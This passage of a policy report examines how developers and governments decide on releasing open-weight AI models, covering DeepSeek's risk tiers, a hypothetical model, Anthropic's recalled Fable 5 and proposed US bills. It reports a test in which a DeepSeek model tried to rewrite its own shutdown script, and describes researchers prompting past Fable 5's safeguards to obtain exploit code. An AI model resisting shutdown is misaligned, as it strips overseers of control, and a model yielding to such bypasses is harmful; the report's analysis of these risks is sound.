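- loss of control, which includes a model copying or improving itself without permission.

*DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that testers look at what a model can do, what it tends to do and how well the measures against misuse work. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that DeepSeek distinguishes between a model that can deceive people and one that is also inclined to.

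Before publishing weights, DeepSeek has to test the model in all four areas without the filters on its servers. ChinaTechNews reports that in a recent test by Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down 40 percent of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12 percent of the time with them.

Testing a model with its filters removed is still less rigorous than what OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because the model keeps its training to refuse, which an attacker would remove by fine-tuning.

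DeepSeek then compares the model with the best models already available and assigns a tier in each risk area.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Complete the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the best open-weight model, but below the best closed models | Analyze how close the model comes to the red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased release and get approval from the company's ethics committee |
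| L3 | Equal to or above the best closed models | Show, and record internally, a margin of safety between the remaining risk and the red lines, and get the committee's approval |

A red line is an outcome DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that the company does not use an overall ranking to set the tiers. Such a ranking could miss a model that has mediocre average scores but is the best in the world at one dangerous task.

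### Larch goes through the tiers

Suppose the company that made Larch adopts DeepSeek's rules, and its tests produce these invented scores out of 100.

| Risk area | Larch | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Larch's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological hazards | 81 | 60 | 78 | L3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 40 | 58 | 70 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 35 | 50 | 65 | L1 |

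The company cannot withhold only the chemistry when it publishes Larch, so the L3 result applies to the whole file. It can still host Larch if the hosted version passes a separate review with the filters on.

To publish the weights, DeepSeek has to show a margin of safety in chemistry. Suppose its red line is guiding a beginner through every step of making a nerve agent, and Larch without filters gets beginners through six of the ten steps. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, so the committee has to decide whether the four missing steps are a large enough margin. It might reasonably say yes if those are the hardest steps, but not if any chemistry textbook covers them.

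If the committee says no, the company can postpone the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技. Suppose it retrains Larch on much less chemistry and its chemistry score falls from 81 to 58. Larch is now L1 in chemistry, but its hacking score still makes it L2, so it goes back to the committee.

### Why an open model reaches the limit sooner

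The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 gives more weight to the circumstances in which people would use a model. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together:

- The deployment environment is the setting in which a model runs, including what it connects to and who oversees it. A published Larch could end up in a hospital, a bank or an anonymous hobby project.
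- The threat source is whoever or whatever could set off the harm. It can be an attacker, and the framework distinguishes four levels of attacker, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups whose resources rival a developer's. It can also be a human error or a fault in the model.
- Enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For open weights, this means whatever a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it.
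- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it. A country that makes DNA suppliers check their orders can tolerate a model with more biological knowledge.

A release crosses the threshold when the setting, the threats and the model's abilities together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues offer no formula for this and call for one overall judgment rather than a separate test for each factor.

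Developers set the triggers lower for open-weight models because publishing weights makes their use harder to control and gives every kind of attacker access at once. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people a year try to misuse a model, and each one who gets its help has a one-in-100 chance of causing serious harm. If the model is hosted, and filters and account bans stop 950 of them, the expected rate is one case of serious harm every two years. Nothing stops the same people from using a downloaded copy, so the expected rate rises to ten cases a year. The model would have to be 20 times less helpful to them to bring the rate back down to that of the hosted service.

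The framework then sorts models into three zones, including green and red. A developer can publish a green model because its risk is broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards. A red model has crossed a red line, so the developer suspends its release until a new evaluation.

Yellow models have risks that are tolerable only with extra precautions. The choice between hosting and publishing matters most for these models because the usual precautions, such as identity checks and filters, work only on a hosted model. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend a restricted or staged release. The developer could host the model or give vetted researchers access while it decides whether to publish.

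Resilience seems the hardest of these considerations to apply. It varies from country to country, but published weights become available in all of them at once, so a developer that has well-prepared countries in mind may publish a model that others cannot handle. Resilience can also improve, so a developer that decides against publishing this year may be able to publish later. Tse and colleagues think open weights can help defenders build their own protections, and that thresholds might rise over time as users find and deal with threats.

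DeepSeek includes loss of control, but Tse and colleagues leave it out because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. Concordia AI's shutdown test is some evidence for DeepSeek's choice, since people who download a model run it without the provider's safeguards. However, rewriting a script in a test falls far short of escaping human control.

The framework came out three months after GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues present the model as an example of staging but do not assign it a zone. It seems very unlikely to have qualified as green, given its browser exploits and how easily Anthropic got past its safeguards. Z.AI's stages were useful only insofar as the company was willing to act on such results.

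### Taking the hacking out of Kimi

A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, some material about hacking had ended up in the training. Moonshot removed it from the text used in mid-training, a later phase of training, and from the exercises on which the model practices tasks and learns from its successes, but kept the general coding material.

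Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar model that it had trained without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the unfiltered model scored 90.5 percent and K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The filtered model therefore fell short on twice as much of the test, 19 percent instead of 9.5. It still did better than its predecessor, so the filtering only slowed the growth of hacking ability in Moonshot's models.

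That is consistent with the company's stated aim of not publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If the absolute frontier includes hosted models, the aim would allow an open model far better at hacking than any earlier open model, as long as some hosted model was at least as good. DeepSeek's rules are stricter on this point, because they would classify as L3 an open model that equaled the best hosted one and require a margin of safety before publication.

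The 81.0 percent figure also applies to Kimi as Moonshot trained it, but an attacker could train it further on puzzles from hacking competitions, which are easy to find. OpenAI gained very little when it trained gpt-oss on such puzzles, but OpenAI had not removed hacking material from gpt-oss in this way, so that result is a poor guide to how much Kimi could relearn.

A model that is worse at finding flaws is also less useful to defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights help organizations secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

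When Moonshot launched Kimi, it said it would publish the weights by November 4. It committed to that date before it could learn anything from hosting the model, and left itself a few weeks at most to do so. A company can still delay publication after announcing a date, but it will find that harder than if it had not announced one.

Like Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent have reduced the hacking ability of models they released, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report.

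### Keeping Mythos behind a service

Anthropic faced a similar problem in April 2026, when it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organizations through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could use it to secure their software. In June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

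Because Anthropic kept the weights private, it could let trusted defenders use the ability that Moonshot tried to train out of Kimi. It could also withdraw access later, as it did with two other hosted models after the US export order in June.

Anthropic alone chose who got access to Mythos, and a small hospital with vulnerable computers was unlikely to be chosen. Researchers without access could not test the model to see whether the restriction was necessary. The restriction also helped for only about four months, until Z.AI released GLM-5.3.

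Holding back Mythos probably hurt Anthropic less than a similar decision would hurt DeepSeek. Anthropic normally keeps its weights private, whereas freely available weights are a large part of DeepSeek's appeal.

### What outsiders can check

DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the company may invite outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek also keeps its model testers organizationally separate from the people who manage releases. That should protect testers from pressure by colleagues trying to meet a launch date, but both groups still work for a company that wants to launch the model.

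Even so, a committee of employees is better than none. The written record required at L3 may be the most useful part, because a member who signs it knows that a court or regulator could ask to see it.

Outsiders can check some of DeepSeek's claims once the weights are public. If DeepSeek rates a model L1 for hacking, anyone with the right hardware can test it against other open models to check the rating. The risk of embarrassment gives DeepSeek a reason to be honest, but outsiders would discover a false rating too late for the model to be recalled.

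The decision is much harder to check. DeepSeek will include a statement in each future model's official description saying which risks it evaluated and why it published. But ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models, so outsiders would know least about the most important releases. They also may not hear about models that the committee rejects, so they may be unable to tell whether it rejects any.

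Anyone who has the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can measure how well it hacks, but repeating Moonshot's comparison also requires the unfiltered version, and publishing that would defeat the purpose of filtering. An outside tester could instead check the comparison by examining both models at Moonshot's offices.

Chinese developers have published little of this evidence. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for severe risks, including the ability to copy themselves, but the newspaper's only source was a person familiar with the matter. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Safety test results had been published for only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31 models. Some of the rest may have been too weak to need testing, but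 Chinese developers do not yet have a long record of openness by which to judge a new policy.

Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access before release and having third parties audit any open model that exceeds the best closed ones. This would fill much of the gap, but it is only a recommendation, and an auditor whom the developer picks and pays may hesitate to report unfavorable findings.

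### What competition does to the decision

A developer that withholds its weights may lose customers to one that publishes them. Inc. Russia notes that businesses that keep confidential data on their own machines could switch from DeepSeek to open models from Alibaba or Moonshot. If those models are just as dangerous, DeepSeek would lose those customers without making anyone safer.

A developer might also withhold weights to make money, because customers who can't download a model may pay to use it on the developer's servers. The developer could then describe the decision as a safety measure, and outsiders who can't see the safety analysis would have no good way to tell whether safety was the real reason.

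Some companies have accepted delays. TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model* reports that on July 12, 2025, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K2, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model to run more safety tests. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, in August, after a delay of less than a month. Z.AI spent an extra two weeks on GLM-5.3. 刘 reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 so that it could improve its safeguards.

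These cases show that companies will sometimes delay a release by weeks or months for safety. They are weaker evidence that a company would cancel a release, since both OpenAI and Z.AI went on to publish. 刘 doubts that companies will keep self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Companies can also change these promises. Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI* reports that DeepSeek will review its policy at least once a year, which lets it correct mistakes but also relax rules that hurt its business.

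### When rivals set the tiers

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies release, so they can change even if the policy doesn't. Other companies' policies have mostly worked differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied in August 2024 used capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. A rival's new release doesn't affect whether a model meets such a threshold.

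DeepSeek's red lines are also meant to describe outcomes that are unacceptable in themselves, but the rules require a red-line analysis only for models in tiers L2 and L3.

Suppose the committee refuses to publish the original Larch, which scored 81 in chemistry, and the company shelves it. Four months later the best closed model scores 90, and Larch drops from L3 to L2. Then a careless rival publishes an open model that scores 85, and Larch drops to L1. If the best open models have also overtaken Larch in hacking, the company can now publish it under the standard procedure, without a red-line analysis or a vote, even though it would help a poisoner as much as it did when the committee refused.

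Publishing a model's weights might add little harm once a rival has released a similar model, since a poisoner could use the rival's instead. But if developers published for that reason, the least careful one would determine how much scrutiny everyone else's models receive.

Comparing models with rivals can also make the rules stricter than intended. DeepSeek compares against closed models available through a hosted service. If the most capable closed model is available only to selected organizations, as Mythos was, a new open model can reach L3 while still being much less capable than that model. Hosted models also refuse many dangerous requests, so testers may underestimate the models' capabilities and set the L3 threshold too low. Both errors lead to more caution, but the threshold could rise suddenly when a company makes its best model available to the public.

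DeepSeek could fix the larger problem by requiring a red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability, whatever its rivals have published. A weak model would still go through review quickly, and Larch would return to the committee. The extra work should be modest, because DeepSeek already has to test every open-weight candidate in all four risk areas without its filters.

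## How governments review models before release today

A developer's own committee can stop a release, but outsiders cannot force it to. The United States, the European Union and China also have some form of official review. Most of this review applies to hosted models, which the developer can still withdraw after release.

| System | Who tests | What they look for | Whether the result binds | Whether it covers open weights |
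|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | CAISI, with experts from other agencies | National security risks, such as hacking and weapons | No | Only if a participating company submits such a model |
| US framework under the June 2026 order | Federal agencies, with the National Security Agency deciding which models qualify | Hacking ability | No | No |
| US export directive of June 2026 | Commerce Department | Risk from two Anthropic models | Yes | No, both models were hosted |
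| EU AI Act | The developer, which answers to the EU's AI Office | Severe risks on a large scale | The developer must test but need not wait for approval | Yes, for the most capable models |
| Chinese rules on public AI services | The service provider and the authorities | Mainly harmful or forbidden content | Yes, for the service | Only when somebody offers the model as a public service in China |

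### Testing by agreement

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements, which CAISI renegotiated. NIST reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on still-unreleased models. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings and further assessment after release.

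CAISI tests whether models could help with biological weapons, carry out automated cyberattacks or act as agents that people might struggle to control. But the companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time. According to The Next Web, CAISI has fewer than 200 staff and cannot demand a model or block a release.

Testing can at least give the government a warning. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposes that companies give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release. If CAISI found a serious hacking risk, it could alert the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, which could pay for help in finding and fixing weak systems. A local election office, for example, could install updates before the release.

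Ball and Frazier think companies would agree because none wants to be blamed for attacks by a model it had kept from federal testers, and because cooperation might prevent stricter rules. The second motive depends on companies expecting stricter rules, and The Next Web points out that the administration's preference for light regulation makes that threat less credible.

Politics could also affect the testing. The White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, a company the administration was in dispute with. Such an episode can do more harm to an office that relies on companies' trust than to one that can compel them to cooperate, though it doesn't show that any test result was biased.

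### Thirty days of early access

The president probably could not have ordered companies to submit their models. The most likely legal basis would have been the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry to meet defense needs. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI testing, and President Trump revoked that order in 2025. Ball and Frazier conclude that forcing a company to hand over a model doesn't fit comfortably within any of the Act's powers.

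Trump's order of June 2, 2026, therefore sets up a voluntary program. According to the White House text, agencies design a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, which might include companies that run power grids or banks.

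The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public might wait longer. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump declined to sign it out of concern for innovation. He signed the order less than two weeks later. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the shorter period was the only substantive change.

The program covers only dangers from hacking. If Larch were very capable in chemistry but mediocre at hacking, the NSA would have no reason under this order to designate it, no matter how much it could help a poisoner. CAISI's agreements cover more kinds of danger.

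Publishing the test could help developers train their models to do badly on it, and might tell attackers what to look for. But secrecy makes the program harder to use and to judge. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model meets the threshold, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria. A foreign developer might also hesitate to give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency.

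### The order to withdraw Fable and Mythos

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on a company that had been cooperating with it.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to organizations in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

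The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

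The letter took effect at once and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, although the letter did not require it to cut off Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

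#### The legal theory

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter could apply to Anthropic only if export law covered the models as technology and letting a foreigner use them counted as exporting them.

Both positions were new, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised that using software over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred.

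If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a colleague from another country, export law can treat that as sending the code to the colleague's home country, which is called a "deemed export". But someone who asks Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is a considerable stretch to call this a release of the model's technology.

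The government's best reply might be that a foreign company could use Fable's answers for distillation. The Harvard essay compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes recover something like the source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude the finished program. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make access to a program an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export.

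The letter's scope was also hard to justify. One rule it cited concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the license requirement applied to citizens of every foreign country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

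On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive struck down. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later.

#### Whether the danger justified it

Anthropic tested how much the Amazon technique added to what people could already do. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. Every model the company tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could also write the one piece of exploit code. If that is right, the technique added almost no risk.

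Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that CAISI handled such assessments and that the letter had not required a review by other agencies. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the episode and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government may have had other evidence, but it did not publish any that would settle the matter.

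Two Republican and two Democratic members of the House had asked for that evidence on June 18. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked which tests had led to the decision, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and, most important for marginal risk, whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability.

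#### How it ended

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the original order as part of an ad hoc regulatory regime.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter to recognize the Amazon technique. The filter blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research.

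The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic continued to coordinate with the government over who else could use Mythos.

The episode is the clearest evidence so far that a developer can recall a hosted model. Anthropic switched off its best models within days of launching them, and no user could keep a working copy. If Fable had been dangerous, the shutdown would have prevented most of the further harm.

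The recall did harm even though the controls lasted less than three weeks. Customers everywhere lost a tool they had started to build on. The Glasswing organizations lost one they were using to find flaws before attackers did, and most of those abroad waited longer to get it back. Foreign governments also learned that Washington could cut off their companies without notice. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* recounts that President Macron of France warned Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI at a lunch in June that this power to cut off access would hurt American AI companies too. Customers who worry about losing access have a reason to prefer downloadable models, because nobody can switch them off.

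In the worked example, hosting Larch first and recalling it if it proved dangerous was worth more than a perfect review. That calculation assumed that nobody would recall a safe model by mistake. If Anthropic is right about the Amazon report, the Fable recall was such a mistake, and the possibility of more makes hosting first somewhat less attractive than the example suggests. It is still much better than having no way to recall a dangerous model released by mistake.

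### How voluntary the voluntary system is

The June 2 order does not authorize mandatory licensing, but Lutnick relied instead on export law, which gives the Commerce Department separate powers.

In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they didn't follow the order's path. Because Kessler is responsible for export licenses, a company may reasonably doubt that it is free to refuse.

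In June, OpenAI showed the government its new GPT-5.6 models. The government asked it to start with a small group of vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. OpenAI also reportedly let the government approve certain customers, according to National Law Review. OpenAI went along with this as a short-term step, but it said the government reviews it had gone through were not sustainable, according to Axios.

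The law doesn't require the largest American developers of hosted models to submit to review, but government pressure makes it partly compulsory. The pressure works because they have American offices, American customers and a service they can turn off. It is also unpredictable. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* observes that CAISI can already assess what models can do, but that no published standard connects its findings to restrictions. A developer therefore can't tell beforehand which result will lead to a delay, or whether a rival with the same result will face one.

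At the hearing, members of both parties criticized the reliance on private letters or asked for clearer rules. Kessler expected the government to make more rules for releasing the most capable models, but said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and outside auditors, though it leaves room for regulation later. Outside auditors could examine a decision to publish weights, which DeepSeek, for example, leaves to an internal committee. But promising to hire an auditor does not commit a company to follow the auditor's conclusions. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself,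 while several bills before Congress would require outside evaluation.

### What export controls can still reach

The letter to Anthropic worked because Anthropic still controlled access to its models. If the company had published Fable's weights on June 9, a letter three days later could only have stopped it from distributing more copies.

US export rules largely reflect this limit. They do not apply to published software that is available to everyone. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the only controls written for model weights. These require a license to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad, with a presumption of refusal for most countries. They exclude open-weight models and closed models trained using fewer than 10^26 calculations, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

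The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was dropping these controls, but according to National Law Review, the government only stopped enforcing them. The text is still in the regulations, so officials could start enforcing it again without a new rule.

If they did, and Larch were above the threshold for calculations, the company would need a license to send the weights to one trusted laboratory in India, but not to publish them for the whole world. The rule makes sense for keeping secret technology from adversaries, since there is no point in licensing the transfer of something anyone can download. It makes much less sense for preventing misuse, because it is strictest about the weights that the fewest people have.

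Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. The most obvious one is before publication, when the developer still has the only copies. Requiring a license at that point would in effect give the government a veto over publishing, a power it does not have over open models under the current rules.

Governments could also control AI development through chips, because developers need thousands of advanced chips to train a leading model and most of the best ones come from American companies. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing exports of one powerful class of Nvidia chip to China case by case. Among other conditions, cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them. Under the unenforced 2025 rules, the United States claims broader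 authority, covering closed weights trained anywhere in the world on American chips.

Chip controls take effect slowly. They can delay or weaken future Chinese models but do nothing about existing ones. They also treat harmless and dangerous models alike, because they apply before a model is trained, when nobody knows what it will be able to do. Some chips also get past the controls. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot, which published Kimi K3's weights that month, of illegally acquiring Nvidia's most powerful chips.

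A government could also ask the cloud companies that rent out hardware to refuse certain published models or customers.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, whether or not they publish the weights. The requirement covers models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. Article 51 presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. The European Commission can also designate models below that figure.

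Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer does the testing itself or arranges for others to do it. The code of practice explains how developers can meet these duties.

The Act's exemption for open-source models is narrow. Article 53 excuses developers who publish their weights under a free license from writing certain technical documents for regulators and business customers. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption.

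If Larch were above the threshold, the company would therefore have to assess it before offering it for download in Europe, just as it would before hosting it there. The same applies to a company in Hangzhou or California, because the Act covers anyone who puts a model on the European market. On paper, the EU is the only one of the three that requires developers to look for severe dangers in a downloadable model.

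Enforcement is harder. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine should matter to Microsoft or Mistral, but it may matter much less to a foreign start-up with few European customers and no European office.

The 2026 amendments came from a Commission proposal of November 2025. It mainly postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and did not remove the testing duties for models with systemic risk.

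### China

China reviews AI services more strictly than the United States or the EU does, but it reviews the service rather than the model file. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, anyone who offers the public in China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and submit details of its algorithm to the authorities. The measures do not apply to organizations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

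A Chinese company that wants to run Larch as a public chatbot has to complete the assessment and filing, and the authorities can object to Larch's answers about politics. A second company that downloads Larch and builds its own chatbot for the Chinese public becomes a provider with the same duties. But the system doesn't cover a chemist in Brazil who downloads the weights, or a person in China who runs them privately.

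The rules still affect the weights to some extent, because developers that want to offer a model at home have to train it to behave acceptably. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese models carry some of this political discipline in their weights when released. But a model trained to avoid forbidden political subjects can still write browser exploits.

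Webster thinks Beijing could certainly stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal means or otherwise. Since it allowed the release of DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, its officials presumably did not consider the risk unacceptable. Webster suggests they may have had several benefits in mind. Free models bring Chinese technology into companies around the world, attract investment and talent to Chinese start-ups, and undercut expensive American services. They also let developers short of chips reach users they could not serve on their own machines.

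Webster doubts that dissidents' use of open models will lead Beijing to restrict them, though some observers expect it to, because the government already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach many people, and the best models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. Webster thinks attacks on Chinese computer systems are more likely to prompt restrictions. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and stronger safeguards against losing control of AI, which fits Webster's view that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

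In October 2026 China proposed new export controls, which made foreign users fear losing access to future Chinese models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can shut off the supply, not as a decision to do so. Like American controls, the Chinese controls could stop only future models. Beijing could also use them for trade or diplomacy, so a refusal to export a model would not necessarily mean that the model was dangerous.

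### Why open weights get the least review

On August 4, 2026, the White House told leading American AI companies that its new testing framework, which grew out of the June order, would not cover open-weight models, according to people familiar with the closed meeting cited in the Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that American open models are exempt too and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

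American review concentrates on releases that a developer could reverse. Anthropic, which could turn Fable off in an evening, faced testing before the launch and a government order after it. A company that published the weights of an equally capable model would be outside the framework, although nobody could turn that model off.

The administration has not given a detailed public reason for the exemption. The closest it has come was at a conference in Las Vegas, where the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also argued that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Industry leaders, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, had been lobbying against restrictions.

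Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* criticizes the exemption of open models from the voluntary 30-day test. It argues that the case for supporting open models is a good reason not to ban them, but that a voluntary test is much less restrictive than a ban. It calls a ban a terrible idea but sees no reason to excuse developers of open models from reducing foreseeable risks. Amodei, who wants compulsory reviews for both open and hosted models, lost the argument over the exemption.

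Cairncross's worry that rules will become obsolete is more serious, because models change faster than agencies write regulations. But the worry applies equally to hosted models, which the framework covers, and officials can update a classified test without a new law.

A stronger practical reason is that the United States cannot make Chinese developers take part. Moonshot and Z.AI are unlikely to submit unreleased models to a process in which the NSA plays a leading role. If only American companies submitted their open models, their releases would be delayed while Chinese rivals published freely. This explains why a voluntary program would achieve little with Chinese models, but it is a weaker reason for exempting American ones, especially any more capable than every model already available for download.

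The difficulty of controlling weights after publication may also have contributed, since officials prefer rules they can enforce. But the same difficulty is the main argument for testing models before release.

The exemption could also affect whether developers publish their models. A company that hosts a dangerous model faces a month of testing and perhaps a letter from the commerce secretary, while a company that publishes one avoids the framework. Few companies would give away an expensive model for that reason alone, but an undecided company might see the lighter treatment as a reason to publish.

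Governments usually test open models after release, when they no longer need the developer's permission. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and comparable overall to an American model from about six months earlier. Hospitals and software companies can learn from such results what attackers now have. Earlier testing was briefly possible with Kimi K3, because Moonshot launched the hosted version on July 16 and promised the weights by July 27. American testers could have spent those 11 days examining it, but if they had found something alarming, they could only have asked Moonshot to wait.

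## Proposals to let governments block a release

A law could let American officials order a developer to wait, not just ask, at least if the developer is within reach of American courts. The idea predates this year's alarm. A Senate bill from the previous Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. There are now at least five detailed proposals, and they differ most in how hard it would be to stop a release.

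*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three similarly designed bills. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would organize the testing of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. A fourth bill gives the main role to the NSA. The fifth proposal, which Anthropic drafted and circulated to lawmakers, would let a court decide whether to block a model.

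| Proposal | Stage | Who tests the model | What it takes to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Introduced December 3, 2026 | Independent verification organizations | Nothing, because a release needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Discussion draft, December 2 | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary judges the model unacceptably dangerous |
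| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Trahan) | Summary of changes, November 19 | Independent verification organizations | The commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk (July text) |
| American AI Security Act (Reps. Gottheimer and Lawler) | Introduced November 10 | NSA | The NSA finishes on time and the developer has not carried out its recommendations |
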